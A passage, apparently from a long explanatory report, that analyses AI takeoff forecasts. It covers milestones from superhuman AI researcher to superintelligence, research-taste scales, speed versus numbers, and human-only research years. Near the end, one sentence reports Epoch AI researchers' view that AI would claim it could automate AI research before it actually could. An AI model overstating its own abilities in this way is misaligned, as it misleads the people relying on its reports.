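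Switching from the median of one company to the median of the whole field makes a much bigger difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading AI company probably has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. The ratio between the same top researcher and the worldwide median would then be at least 9.75 instead of 3.25, and a SIAR would need at least 95 times the top researcher's taste (9.75 squared). With the tenfold figure, it would need over a thousand times.

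The AI Futures Project's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) compares AI with humans in every profession, so the requirement would vary with the size and competence of each profession. To correct for this, the project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job in question. The SIAR definition has no such correction. This is defensible for forecasting what happens inside one company, whose present staff sets the pace that AI would speed up, but it makes the label hard to compare between companies or over time.

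The TasteVal result raises the same question. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and took the best attempt on each, so the model had to beat the best of roughly three people. If those people were random members of the AI Futures Model's imaginary staff, the best of three would have about 1.4 times the median's taste on average. A model with 2.3 times the best expert's taste would then have about 3.3 times the median's, slightly below the 3.7 of the top researcher in a thousand. By that estimate, Opus 5.5 would still fall short of a SAR's taste, even though it beat the best human on the test. The conversion is rough because the experts may have been much better than random members of staff. They had research experience directly related to their tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that a multiplier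 holds only relative to the tasks, the compute budget, the coding AI and the skill of the people who set the baseline.

### What salaries show about the gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in pay as evidence that researchers differ widely in ability. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives ballpark figures of around $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and over $30 million for a superstar. It says "the naive explanation" for this gap is that superstars are simply vastly superior, perhaps because they have excellent taste in algorithms and experiments.

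A very large difference in pay can reflect a modest difference in ability, because a company that spends billions of dollars on compute gains a great deal from a researcher who uses it even slightly better, and it has to outbid rivals who would gain as much. If good taste saves 5% of a billion dollars, it is worth $50 million. Since the SIAR definition squares the human gap, using pay as a direct measure of ability would place the milestone much too far away. Salaries are evidence that the best researchers are worth more than the median ones, but they can't establish whether the ratio is 3 or 10.

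The survey question has a different weakness in that it compares whole companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a company's current mix of researchers already gets half the benefit, on a log scale, of having only the best. By that guess, the current staff is 2.5 times as productive as a staff of median researchers, and replacing everyone with the best would multiply productivity by another 2.5. The AI Futures Model instead uses the staff's average research taste. Under its lognormal distribution, that average is only about 1.1 times the median, because so few people are outstanding.

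A researcher who had discussed the model with two of its developers objected to the averaging. He thought the top 0.3% of people at a company must contribute more than their share, because they can set the direction for everyone else. Lifland agreed that an average wasn't ideal and said the group had meant to change it but hadn't got to it in time. The objection is strong, but it mainly affects how much a company would gain from reaching a SAR. If the best people already steer most of the research, copies of them would add less than the averaging implies. The objection matters much less for the distance from SAR to SIAR, which is a ratio between two individual levels of ability.

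### Whether the scale holds past the best human

The same researcher also questioned the scale itself, saying he had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median would have 50 times better research ideas. That figure comes from the model's assumption that every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, and only the first three of those nine SDs correspond to people anyone could have worked with.

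Lifland replied that the model places a limit on taste, so gains shrink at high levels, and that a constant factor per SD is a good approximation only around the human range. The lognormal scale therefore gives the SIAR 51 times the median's taste only before the limit takes effect, and the simulated SIAR should have somewhat less.

For the human range, Lifland cited another survey, with 12 respondents, which tested whether a standard deviation (SD) of ability is worth as much near the top as lower down. On the model's curve, a researcher at the 90th percentile should have 1.7 times the median's taste, and the best of a thousand should have about 2.2 times the taste of the 90th percentile. If returns to ability were falling among the best researchers, the step from the 90th percentile to the top would be worth less per SD than the whole distance from the median to the top. The median ratio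 between the two was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100. Both are close to 1, so the survey shows no clear flattening. Lifland said to take it with "a huge grain of salt".

The answer supports the lognormal assumption up to roughly the level of the best humans, but it is little evidence about the remaining 6 SDs. The twelve respondents could judge only colleagues they had met, so their answers can't show whether the distribution stops being lognormal just above the best of those colleagues. The survey also isn't independent of the method, since the ratio falls from 1.01 to 0.95 when the assumed headcount changes.

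Kwa's simpler model at METR avoids the problem because it doesn't require superhuman research taste. In most of its simulations, growing compute and continued automation still raise research output to between 300 and 3,000 times today's level by 2035. Doubts about what 9 SDs would mean therefore affect forecasts of how fast an AI company would advance after automating its research, but they do little to weaken the case for very large gains within a decade.

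If the scale does bend, the two definitions of a SIAR no longer describe the same AI. *AI 2027* sets the value of a SIAR's work at the square of the human ratio, whatever rank that requires, while the AI Futures Model sets the rank and derives the value from it. Suppose that each SD above the best human adds only half as much to the logarithm of taste as each SD below. A SIAR defined by rank, at 9.3 SDs above the median, would then have only 3.7 times the top researcher's taste instead of 14. An AI would need to be about 15 SDs above the median to have 14 times the top researcher's taste.

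## Speed, numbers and quality as ways to exceed human researchers

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is defined by the quality of its research, but an AI can also exceed human researchers by working faster or running in more copies. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is no more skilled than the best human, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that it would make software progress 25 times faster. To reach that figure, they had to estimate how much speed, numbers and skill would each contribute.

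### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", by something like several orders of magnitude. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

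A mind running at 10,000 times the speed of a human brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To illustrate collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's means of communication and a million times as many people. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. A quality superintelligence, in his account, would be at least as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. He attributes much of the human lead to specific features of the brain, such as those that make complex language possible, since some large animals probably have more raw computing power.

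Bostrom thinks each form could eventually develop the technology to build the other two, so all three could end up able to do the same things. But he doubts that they can be definitively ranked by what they can do directly. Speed helps most with long series of steps that must be done in order. Numbers help most with problems that people can split into parts and check separately. He does call quality the most capable form "in some vague sense", because some problems may not split that way, and then no number of ordinary minds could solve them. For example, he doubts that a large group of mediocre writers could have matched Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

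*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, argues that speed should always be at least as good as numbers, because ten people have to divide a task and keep each other informed, while one person thinking ten times faster doesn't. The post considers one exception, that a group has more varied knowledge and approaches, but replies that a single fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. The argument seems right for work that consists only of thinking, but it matters less in AI research, where the fast mind and the group both have to wait for the same experiments.

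The three forms are therefore better understood as separate dimensions than as successive steps, although *AI 2027* arranges them as steps. Its SARs exceed the best human only in speed and numbers, and its SIARs improve on SARs only in quality. It is unclear whether a SIAR would be a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because he measures quality by the gap between species, while the milestone uses the gap between human colleagues.

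### What thirty times the speed is worth

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company that replaces every researcher and engineer with a digital copy who finishes tasks 30 times faster. If research required only thinking, progress would also be 30 times faster. But the company has no more chips than before, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much experiment compute per hour of thinking time.

To estimate how much this would slow research, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked researchers how their speed depends on compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 answers, about a quarter of respondents thought ten times as much compute would make them less than 20% faster, and more than a third thought it would more than double their speed. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was 1.18 times the current speed with ten times the compute, and 0.6 times with a tenth of it, where answers ranged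 from 0.2 to 1. Since these six probably depended less on compute than researchers at leading AI companies, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4.

They then extended the estimate from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one and concluded that researchers would keep about 22% of their speed. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of 6.6, which they rounded to 7. The 22% is a little too low by their own formula. If each tenfold cut leaves 40% of the speed, a thirtyfold cut leaves 0.4^(log 30 ÷ log 10), or 0.4^1.48, which is about 26%, and the speedup would be closer to 8.

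That slip matters much less than the choice of 40%. With the Slack poll's unadjusted median of 60%, the same formula leaves 47% of the speed after a thirtyfold cut in compute, for a speedup of 14. With the lowest answer, 20%, the speedup is just under 3. The formula also assumes that each tenfold cut reduces speed by the same proportion. The Slack respondents expected to lose far more from a tenfold cut than they would gain from a tenfold increase, which suggests that the proportional loss grows as compute becomes scarcer and that the 26% figure is too high.

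After making this estimate, the forecasters remembered that AIs don't sleep. An AI that does tasks 30 times faster than a person and never stops is in some sense 60 or 100 times faster. Lifland would have raised the estimate from 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because their polls had asked about a tenfold cut in compute and he didn't trust the answers to hold for a hundredfold cut.

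### Copies, skill and sameness

Kokotajlo and Lifland then changed the imaginary company step by step until it had a workforce of SARs.

| Step | Effect on the speed of software progress (90% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | × 7 | Polls of 185 and 6 people, adjusted by judgement |
| There are 30 times as many of them | × 3 (1.5 to 6) | Brainstorming |
| All are as good as the best researcher | × 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | Survey of 8 people |
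| All are near-copies of each other | × 0.25 to 0.95 | A self-described wild guess |
| Result | × 26 (8 to 139) | |

Thirty times as many researchers can't run 30 times as many experiments on the same chips, but they can put more thought into each one, checking the design for bugs and making sure it tests the right hypothesis. They can also watch experiments as they run and stop them once starting the next one would be more useful. Some can work on subjects that need little compute, such as theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that all this would triple the pace. Their estimate applies to a staff already working 30 times faster and short of compute, so the same increase in numbers might raise the pace more if the staff worked at ordinary human speed.

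The skill factor is the gain from replacing the current mix of staff with only its best people, as implied by the survey of eight.

The last step reduces the total because thousands of copies of one AI could all have the same blind spot, whereas human researchers with different backgrounds may notice what others miss. Without this step, the result would be 7 × 3 × 2.5, or about 52. The middle of the guessed range on a log scale is about 0.5, which halves that result. This guess has almost no evidence behind it, but it changes the total about as much as the survey of researchers' skill does.

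### Two other estimates

In one of two other estimates of the multiplier, the forecasters multiplied all the separate improvements they could think of, starting from the fivefold speedup they expected from superhuman coders. For example, they guessed factors of 1.5 to 3 for smaller experiments, 2 to 8 for better research taste from more thinking, and 1.5 to 5 for better taste from more skill. The product was 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. They set this estimate aside because it felt too high.

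The remaining method used a March 2024 survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each person at their company, all working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. Their estimates of the resulting speedup in overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that mean to estimate the speedup in software progress alone, then multiplied by 2.5 for skill and got 24, with an interval from 5 to 112.

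The five respondents also estimated the speedups from separate improvements, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. Multiplied together, these estimates came to about 14, almost three times the overall figure they gave directly. People seem to overestimate when they break a speedup into parts, perhaps because the parts overlap. This is a better reason to distrust the figure of 417 than a feeling that it was too high, though dividing it by 3 would still leave about 140.

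Kokotajlo and Lifland found it surprising that the other two methods gave nearly the same answer, 26 and 24, and settled on 25. Both methods use the same factor of 2.5 for skill. Before that factor is applied, 30 times the speed and numbers is worth 7 × 3 = 21 by the table's method and 10 by the survey of five. The totals match only because the forecasters reduced the first for lost diversity and not the second. The reduction belongs in both, since the survey described copies of every employee, and making them all copies of the best would lose the same variety. With it, the survey method would give about 12.

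### Returns to parallel labour

Later models replace the guessed factor of 3 with a formula. The AI Futures Model takes roughly the square root of parallel coding labour, so 100 times as much labour is equivalent to making coders 10 times faster, and 30 times as much to making them about 5.5 times faster. The model then combines coding with experiment compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, predicts that this compute will increasingly limit research. Lifland estimates the speedup from unlimited coding labour at about fifteenfold, but this is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201.

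Kwa's simpler model for METR also has diminishing returns to labour, but applies them to research output as a whole. Output grows as labour raised to a power, which Kwa put at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a square root. Thirty times the labour would then multiply output by 1.4 to 2.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 3 corresponds to a power of 0.32, just above the top of Kwa's range.

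In any formula of this kind, a company can reach any speed with enough researchers, even if the number is absurd. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions that assumption. Standard economic models allow that twice as many researchers may not make twice as much progress, but they don't include a limit on how many can usefully work at once. If there is such a limit, progress depends on how quickly technology raises it as well as on how quickly the research workforce grows. Epoch AI still expects automated research to lead to explosive technological progress, but thinks the usual evidence is not enough to forecast when.

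A rough historical estimate suggests that adding researchers may do little to increase total output. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, PhilGoetz reported that, on four lists of significant advances, the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, so total output had hardly changed. He blamed the way science is organised, since no scientist can read more than a tiny share of what the others publish.

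Another commenter thought that the easy discoveries had run out. After publishing a simple experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, he found that each later experiment had to be much harder. He doubted that science would keep its present pace with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s. If he is right, the historical record is weak evidence about the multiplier for SARs, which compares two workforces with the same discoveries left to make.

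### Greenblatt's million researchers

Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that when AI research and development is fully automated, a company could run the equivalent of 20,000 instances at 50 times human speed, each roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Multiplying the two numbers gives the labour of a million researchers. He described this workforce as a million people, nearly all as good as the best, who can merge in groups of 50 into one person who thinks 50 times faster.

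Greenblatt reached the figure of 50 by multiplying four factors: 3 for working at all hours without getting tired, 5 for direct speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for spending more computation where it is needed or handing work to a cheaper and faster model. The product is 60, which he rounded down because he wanted a simple number and worried that he was overestimating. Only the first two factors, which multiply to 15, are speed in Bostrom's sense. Better coordination is an advantage of groups, so the 50 also includes some of what Bostrom would call collective superintelligence.

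*AI 2027* arrives at a similar workforce. OpenBrain, a fictional leading company, has compute equal to ten million Nvidia H100 AI chips. Using 5% of it for automated research, OpenBrain can run 200,000 copies, which do as much as 50,000 agents working 30 times faster than the best humans, or the labour of 1.5 million people. The definition requires 30 agents for each human researcher, so OpenBrain would have about 1,700 researchers. Greenblatt's workforce has fewer instances, but each is faster. If *AI 2027*'s estimates for the effects of speed and numbers are extended to Greenblatt's figures, both workforces would speed up research by a little over 20 times, before any adjustment for skill or diversity.

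Greenblatt's figure of 50 times human speed includes the gain from working around the clock, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 30 does not. Greenblatt's AIs would therefore be slower per hour worked, at about 17 times human speed.

### A million median researchers against one SIAR

Each of Greenblatt's million researchers is nearly as good as the best human. Suppose instead that one company employs a million people, all exactly at the median for researchers at an AI company, and a rival has one SIAR. Both companies have the same compute and enough coders to carry out any experiment, so they differ only in who chooses the experiments and interprets the results. By the definitions in the two models, the SIAR has between 34 and 51 times the median researcher's taste.

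The case for the million is that taste matters only when a company can't test everything. If an experiment takes a few minutes on one chip, the million can propose a million ideas, test them all and keep the best, without knowing in advance which will work. They can also specialise more narrowly than any existing staff and check each other's reasoning. One SIAR at human speed, running as many experiments, would soon have more results than it could read. Davidson and Houlden express better AI as an equivalent number of additional workers, which assumes that some number of workers can always match it.

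But the million researchers have no more chips than the SIAR, so if experiments need a lot of compute, they can't test most of their ideas. They would have to discard the same bad ideas that the SIAR discards, which is what taste means. Voting would help if their mistakes were unrelated, but researchers who learned from the same papers tend to share the same mistaken expectations, and adding more researchers wouldn't correct those.

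Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates suggest that the million researchers would have only 2 to 8 times the research taste of an ordinary staff, when they need at least 34 times. The range is the forecasters' guess, in the method that gave 417, of how much SARs would improve taste through quantity alone. The SARs provide 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies, or 900 times the labour, which is about the increase from a thousand researchers to a million. Even this range is generous, because part of the SARs' advantage is speed, which is worth more than numbers, and the forecasters thought that method's total was too high.

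The million would do better if they were a random sample instead of identical. In a million draws from the AI Futures Model's distribution, the best person would have about 7.5 times the median's taste, and about a thousand people would be as good as the top researcher at a typical company. If the rest followed their lead, the company would gain a great deal, though it would still have less than a sixth of the SIAR's taste. MegaEarth is so impressive because its population includes rare geniuses, who provide most of the benefit, so the example is weak evidence of what a million ordinary minds could do.

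The SIAR would probably win at AI research as companies do it now, with large, costly experiments. The million could win if research shifted towards work that needs less compute, where they would be strongest. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to make this shift, and he gives it as one reason to expect a slightly faster takeoff than the model predicts.

### Carlsen against the chess engine

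Kokotajlo and Lifland claim that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would never be as good as the top chess programs even if he studied chess for billions of years. They use the example to criticise how Davidson measures the returns to software research. Davidson mostly looks at how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result, and doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is too little, because an old method might need an enormous amount of compute to match a new result, or might never match it.

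The claim is convincing if Carlsen has to study first and then play under normal tournament rules. He could write a huge amount of analysis, but he couldn't consult it during the game. His memory is limited, and after enough years new knowledge would displace old. During the game he would still examine only a handful of positions in the time the program takes to examine billions.

It is much less convincing if he gets the billions of years during the game, along with pencil and paper. A chess program is a list of simple steps, and a patient person can carry out any such list. *Superintelligence 5* raises the general puzzle of whether a quality superintelligence is anything more than a very fast human if people can perform any computation by hand. Suppose a program examines 100 million positions a second and takes three minutes over a move, and Carlsen needs a full day to work through each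 position by hand. One move would take him about 50 million years. A game of 60 moves would take him about 3 billion years, and he would play exactly as well as the program.

Some readers of the post doubted that a person could do such a long calculation without mistakes. One reader replied that even people who got 5% of the steps wrong could catch their errors, for example by repeating the work. A harder objection to answer is that a monkey with an unlimited computer still couldn't get what it wanted, because it wouldn't know what to tell the computer to do. Carlsen can match the program by hand only because other people have already worked out the steps, which is the part that takes intelligence. A mind that can't work them out doesn't gain the ability by thinking faster.

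People did invent chess programs, though, so a Carlsen with billions of years might have invented one himself. In Bostrom's terms, this would be indirect reach, since Carlsen would be building a better player rather than becoming one. Similarly, a company's very fast but merely human-level AI researchers might never match the judgment of a SIAR, but they could still discover how to train one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are therefore right that speed can't practically replace quality in chess, where even the favourable version takes 3 billion years for a single game. They also suggest that some jumps in quality may be "effectively infinite", but that would require a problem that no human-level mind could find a way to solve in any amount of time. Chess isn't such a problem, and nobody knows whether AI research contains any.

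## From superhuman AI research to superintelligence in every field

The definition of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) covers only AI research, so a SIAR could be useless at law or bridge design. The last two milestones cover virtually all cognitive tasks. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) has to match the best human experts at these tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to beat them by a wide margin. Forecasters put both in the same sequence as the research milestones because they expect most of what makes an AI good at AI research to make it good at everything else.

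### What a TED-AI has to do

The AI Futures Project defines a TED-AI as an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it were dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, because there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

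At that rate, doing all 95% would take almost five times as much compute as the country has, so an AI could qualify long before there was enough compute to run it in every office. The condition still excludes a system that needs so much compute that it could replace only a few thousand star experts. Because of the word "any", the AI also can't meet the condition by picking the jobs that take the least compute.

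Doing 95% of jobs is a much stricter requirement than doing 95% of tasks. If every job consisted of 20 tasks and the AI's failures were spread randomly among them, an AI that could do 95% of tasks could fully do only 36% of jobs. To do 95% of jobs, it would need to do about 99.7% of tasks. Real weaknesses cluster, so the required share of tasks is probably lower, but a few gaps in an AI's abilities could still prevent it from fully doing many jobs.

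In another way, the test is weaker than its name suggests. A company could replace its accountants with an AI that was only as good as a typical accountant, and this would seem to count as fully automating the job. Greenblatt's earlier definition, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, avoids this problem by requiring the AI to strictly dominate top experts in virtually all tasks that people can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing at most five times as much. He later explained in a comment on the post that an employer would strictly prefer such an AI to any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience of a particular job in fields such as mechanical engineering or drone development. The three months of preparation in the AI Futures Project's test presumably make a similar allowance for what people learn on the job.

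### Twice the gap in every profession

An ASI has to pass the same 95% test at a higher standard, leading the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. To make professions of different sizes comparable, the AI Futures Project uses the median of SAT takers who have all trained for the job, which can raise the standard a great deal.

Suppose the best theoretical physicist is worth 8 median physicists, and the median physicist is worth 4 median SAT takers with the same training. Measured against real physicists, an ASI would have to be worth 8² = 64 times as much as the best physicist. Measured against the SAT takers, the best physicist's lead is 8 × 4 = 32, so the ASI would have to be worth 32² = 1,024 times as much as the best physicist. In a job that almost anyone can enter, the two medians would be close together and the standard would hardly change. Using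 the imaginary population of trained SAT takers therefore stops selective entry from lowering the standard, as selective hiring can for a SIAR.

The change removes the effect of a profession's size only if the best human also comes from the imaginary population. If "the best human" still means the best person now doing the job, the standard remains easier to meet in small professions, because the best of a small group is closer to the median. The project's stated reason for the change suggests that the best human does come from the imaginary population, but the definition mentions only the median.

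In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland used real professionals for comparison and required the AI to have twice the human gap at "every" cognitive task. Taken literally, that definition excludes an AI that falls short on a single task, so the newer one is easier to apply.

Other definitions of superintelligence use different standards, such as Bostrom's gap between species. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combined intelligence of large collections of top human experts, and uses "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. An AI that slightly outdid such a group would be superintelligent by this definition, but its lead might be much smaller than the AI Futures Project requires. The project had "basically" abandoned the term AGI by December 2025, but AGI means TED-AI in the charts of its August revision, *Q2.5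 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### One and a half jumps

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the distance from SIAR to ASI in multiples of the jump from SAR to SIAR. They thought an AI would need a bit less than one such jump to extend the required lead from one company to the whole field, and about half a jump more to extend it to all cognitive tasks.

Their other estimates can be used to check the part about the whole field. On a logarithmic scale, let g be the top researcher's lead over the company's median researcher, and let h be that median researcher's lead over the median of the field. The SIAR is 2g above the top researcher. If the top researcher is also the best in the field, an ASI has to be 2(g + h) above that person, which is 2h above the SIAR. One jump is 2g, so the distance from the SIAR to an ASI is h ÷ g jumps.

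Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that h is slightly smaller than g. They guessed that the median machine-learning professional is a bit better than the weakest researcher at a leading company, who might be as far below the company's median as the top researcher is above it. They also guessed that h is a factor of at least 3, and possibly 10, in research taste. With their surveyed ratio of 3.25 for g, the same formula converts a factor of 3 to 0.93 jumps, which fits "a bit less than one", and a factor of 10 to 1.95 jumps, which alone exceeds their estimate for the whole distance.

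They first put the total at 1.25 jumps, then raised it to 1.5 because they expected r, the returns to software research, to be "increasing". They presumably meant "decreasing", since rising returns would make the distance easier to cover, and they later lowered their estimate of an ASI's research speed because r would fall. So about a sixth of the 1.5 jumps represents research getting harder, not additional ability. The 80% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.5 jumps, and its lower end is less than the half jump they allowed just for spreading to other tasks. The estimate as a whole translates into a median of 95 human-only years.

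The half jump measures a gain in AI research ability, even though it stands for progress in other fields. Half a jump multiplies research taste by 3.25. The claim is that by the time an AI's abilities in law, chemistry and every other field reach the standard for ASI, its taste in AI research will have improved by about that factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated the effect on the AI R&D progress multiplier. A full jump multiplies it by about 10, so 1.25 jumps would raise it from the SIAR's 250 to about 4,400. They reduced this to 2,000 to allow for diminishing returns.

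The December 2025 model keeps the same idea for TED-AI. One parameter sets how many median-to-top gaps above a SAR the AI must be to count as a TED-AI, and a SIAR is two gaps above a SAR by definition. The model simulates coding and research taste but not law or chemistry, so it infers general ability from AI research ability, which the AI Futures Project calls a "very rough" translation. An unfavourable value for the TED-AI parameter can stretch the time from automated coder (AC) to ASI beyond six and a half years without changing how AI research works in the model.

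### Whether skill at AI research transfers

Kokotajlo and Lifland argued briefly that the gap is small. Once an AI is extremely good at AI research, they expect many of its skills to carry over to other domains, especially if developers train it in environments designed to teach general skills. AI research does involve general abilities that most mental work needs.

There is also an indirect route, which seems stronger. AI researchers develop better ways of training AI, so a SIAR that knew no law could design a system that learned law quickly. The forecast therefore requires that other fields be learnable with the data and feedback a company can obtain, not that research taste be useful in a courtroom.

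That requirement is the weakest part of the premise. Research taste may be largely a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from seeing how experiments turn out. If so, excellent taste in AI research is little evidence of taste in materials science, which an AI would have to acquire from materials science experiments. Textbooks and interviews with experts would help, but the rules go out of date as a field moves on. AI research has an unusual advantage because its experiments run on the same chips as the AI. In a field whose experiments take months in a laboratory, better thinking would reduce the number of experiments needed but wouldn't make each one finish sooner.

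The definitions avoid much of this difficulty. A biologist who works at a laboratory bench doesn't have a remote job and so isn't among the 95%, and Greenblatt excludes the narrow experience engineers gain in particular jobs. An AI could therefore meet the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI and still need years of physical trials to develop a drug. The narrower definition makes the half-jump estimate more plausible, but reaching ASI would then imply less about how soon the physical world changes.

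Uneven ability is also a problem for a single ladder, which assumes that an AI's general ability can be inferred from its research ability. To become a TED-AI, an AI has to overcome nearly all its weaknesses relative to people, including any that hardly matter in AI research. Poor vision might not slow down an AI that works with code and text, but it would rule out many remote jobs that depend on images or drawings. How long such a weakness lasts depends on how much effort developers put into fixing it, which a count of jumps in AI research ability doesn't measure.

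### Whether AI research is automated before other work

The ladder also rests on the assumption that AI masters AI research before other fields. This order fits the narrative, described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion. Lifland told AXRP that in the *AI 2027* scenario, the intelligence explosion happens in 2027 and the industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots, follows in 2028.

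Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against this narrative in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. One reason is that R&D has historically explained only about 20% of labour productivity growth, while most of the rest came from giving workers more capital. They also doubt that automating AI research would set off much of an explosion, because research depends on experiment compute and data as well as labour.

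Unlike those two points, Erdil and Barnett's argument about jobs determines the order of the milestones. They write that most of a researcher's work does not consist of "reasoning tasks". It depends on agency, on handling images and other kinds of input, and on staying coherent over long stretches of work. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, automating most other jobs will also be feasible. If so, an AI would reach the SAR and TED-AI milestones at about the same time.

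Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they agree about the broad abilities but still expect AI research to be automated early, because companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, the data is easy for them to get, and the work relies on cognitive skills. They pointed out that coding has been among the jobs most susceptible to automation so far. Greenblatt gave similar reasons in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode. He said AI is especially good at AI research because companies try very hard to make it so, and because the work is fairly easy to verify and suits step-by-step improvement by an AI.

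Coding is good evidence that effort and data can make AI improve faster at one kind of work than at others, but it is weaker evidence about the researcher's whole job. In Greenblatt's trials, AI agents did much better on software than on a research problem, where they were poor at choosing ideas. If choosing ideas needs the same general judgment as running a business or a legal case, Erdil and Barnett are right about the last stage of automating research, even if AI has long since taken over the coding. The question was still open as of October 2026. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI R&D, though it would claim that it could.

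Kokotajlo and Lifland's two premises are also in tension. The more the early automation of AI research depends on special advantages, such as plentiful data and easy checking, the less an AI's success there should carry over to fields without them. If it depends more on general abilities, other jobs are more likely to be automated at the same time. Both premises could hold if the other fields lack only training effort, which automated researchers could supply, but both would fail if those fields lack a way to check answers.

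If broad automation arrived early, it could speed up progress through the later milestones, since AI would also help to design and build chips. For this reason, Lifland forecasts a faster takeoff than his model does. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, instead limited how long the simulated AI could take to get from AC to TED-AI. He drew the limit at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

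### Whether TED-AI could come before SIAR

The December model's announcement lists TED-AI after SIAR, but the definitions don't guarantee that order. A SIAR must surpass the best human AI researchers by twice the gap between them and the median researcher, while a TED-AI must only match the best humans in nearly all fields. TED-AI would come first if an AI that matches the best AI researchers went on to match the best people in other fields before gaining that lead in AI research.

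By *AI 2027*'s estimate of transfer, TED-AI would come before SIAR. The estimate allows half a SAR-to-SIAR jump, which is one median-to-top gap. If the same allowance applied to an AI that had just become a SAR, it would become a TED-AI when its research taste was 3.25 times that of the top human researcher, and a SIAR only at 10.6 times. Erdil and Barnett's argument puts TED-AI even earlier. But the allowance might not apply to a SAR, because Kokotajlo and Lifland made it for an AI that was already a SIAR and could presumably build better training for other fields. SIAR would come first if a SAR needed more than twice the allowance, or if weaknesses like poor vision lasted.

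TED-AI could even come before SAR. A SAR must exercise its research taste using 1% of one company's compute, so an AI that was equally skilled but cost fifty times as much to run would fail this requirement but might still meet TED-AI's more generous compute condition. AI researchers hold very few of the country's remote jobs, so an AI could automate 95% of remote jobs and still be mediocre at AI research.

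In a takeoff as fast as *AI 2027*'s, people might not be able to observe the order in which the milestones arrive. The median simulated time from SIAR to ASI was about two months, less than the three months a TED-AI gets to prepare in the AI Futures Project's test.

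## Measuring gaps in years of human-only research

In the *AI 2027* simulation, the median time from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is about two months. That figure depends on an estimate that human researchers would need 95 years to do the same work by themselves.

### What the human researchers may use

The gap between two milestones, in human-only years, is how long a company's staff would take to get from an AI at the first milestone, such as a superhuman coder (SC), to an AI at the next without the first AI's help. In this hypothetical, the company has just built the first AI, and the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same. The staff can't use more computation to train the new AI than the company used to train the first, so all the progress has to come from better software.

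Kokotajlo and Lifland let the researchers use AI in what they call a "static role". The researchers can run experiments on the SC, generate training data with it and train other models on its outputs, but they can't use it to propose or code experiments or to improve the training process. In the last gap, the researchers would work for 95 years without consulting the company's AI, which could choose experiments far better than any of them.

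The forecasters set the numbers of researchers and chips by extending trends for OpenBrain, their fictional leading company, as if nobody had automated any research. They compare every company's AI with this baseline. If the baseline were each company's own staff and chips, a company could raise its AI R&D progress multiplier by firing people, since the remaining researchers would make slower progress without AI. Extra chips would raise it too, because AI makes better use of large amounts of compute than people do. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that these rules seem inelegant and ask for better ones.

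Measuring a gap in years of human-only research separates its size from the speed at which AI crosses it. Two forecasters who disagree about how long a company would take to get from one milestone to the next can then find out whether they disagree about the difficulty of the research or the usefulness of the AI. The two main constraints on progress also affect different parts of the calculation. A shortage of compute for experiments lowers the AI speed multiplier, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lengthens the human-only gap. Counting the difficulty of finding ideas in both parts would make the forecast too slow.

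### Four years, then a formula

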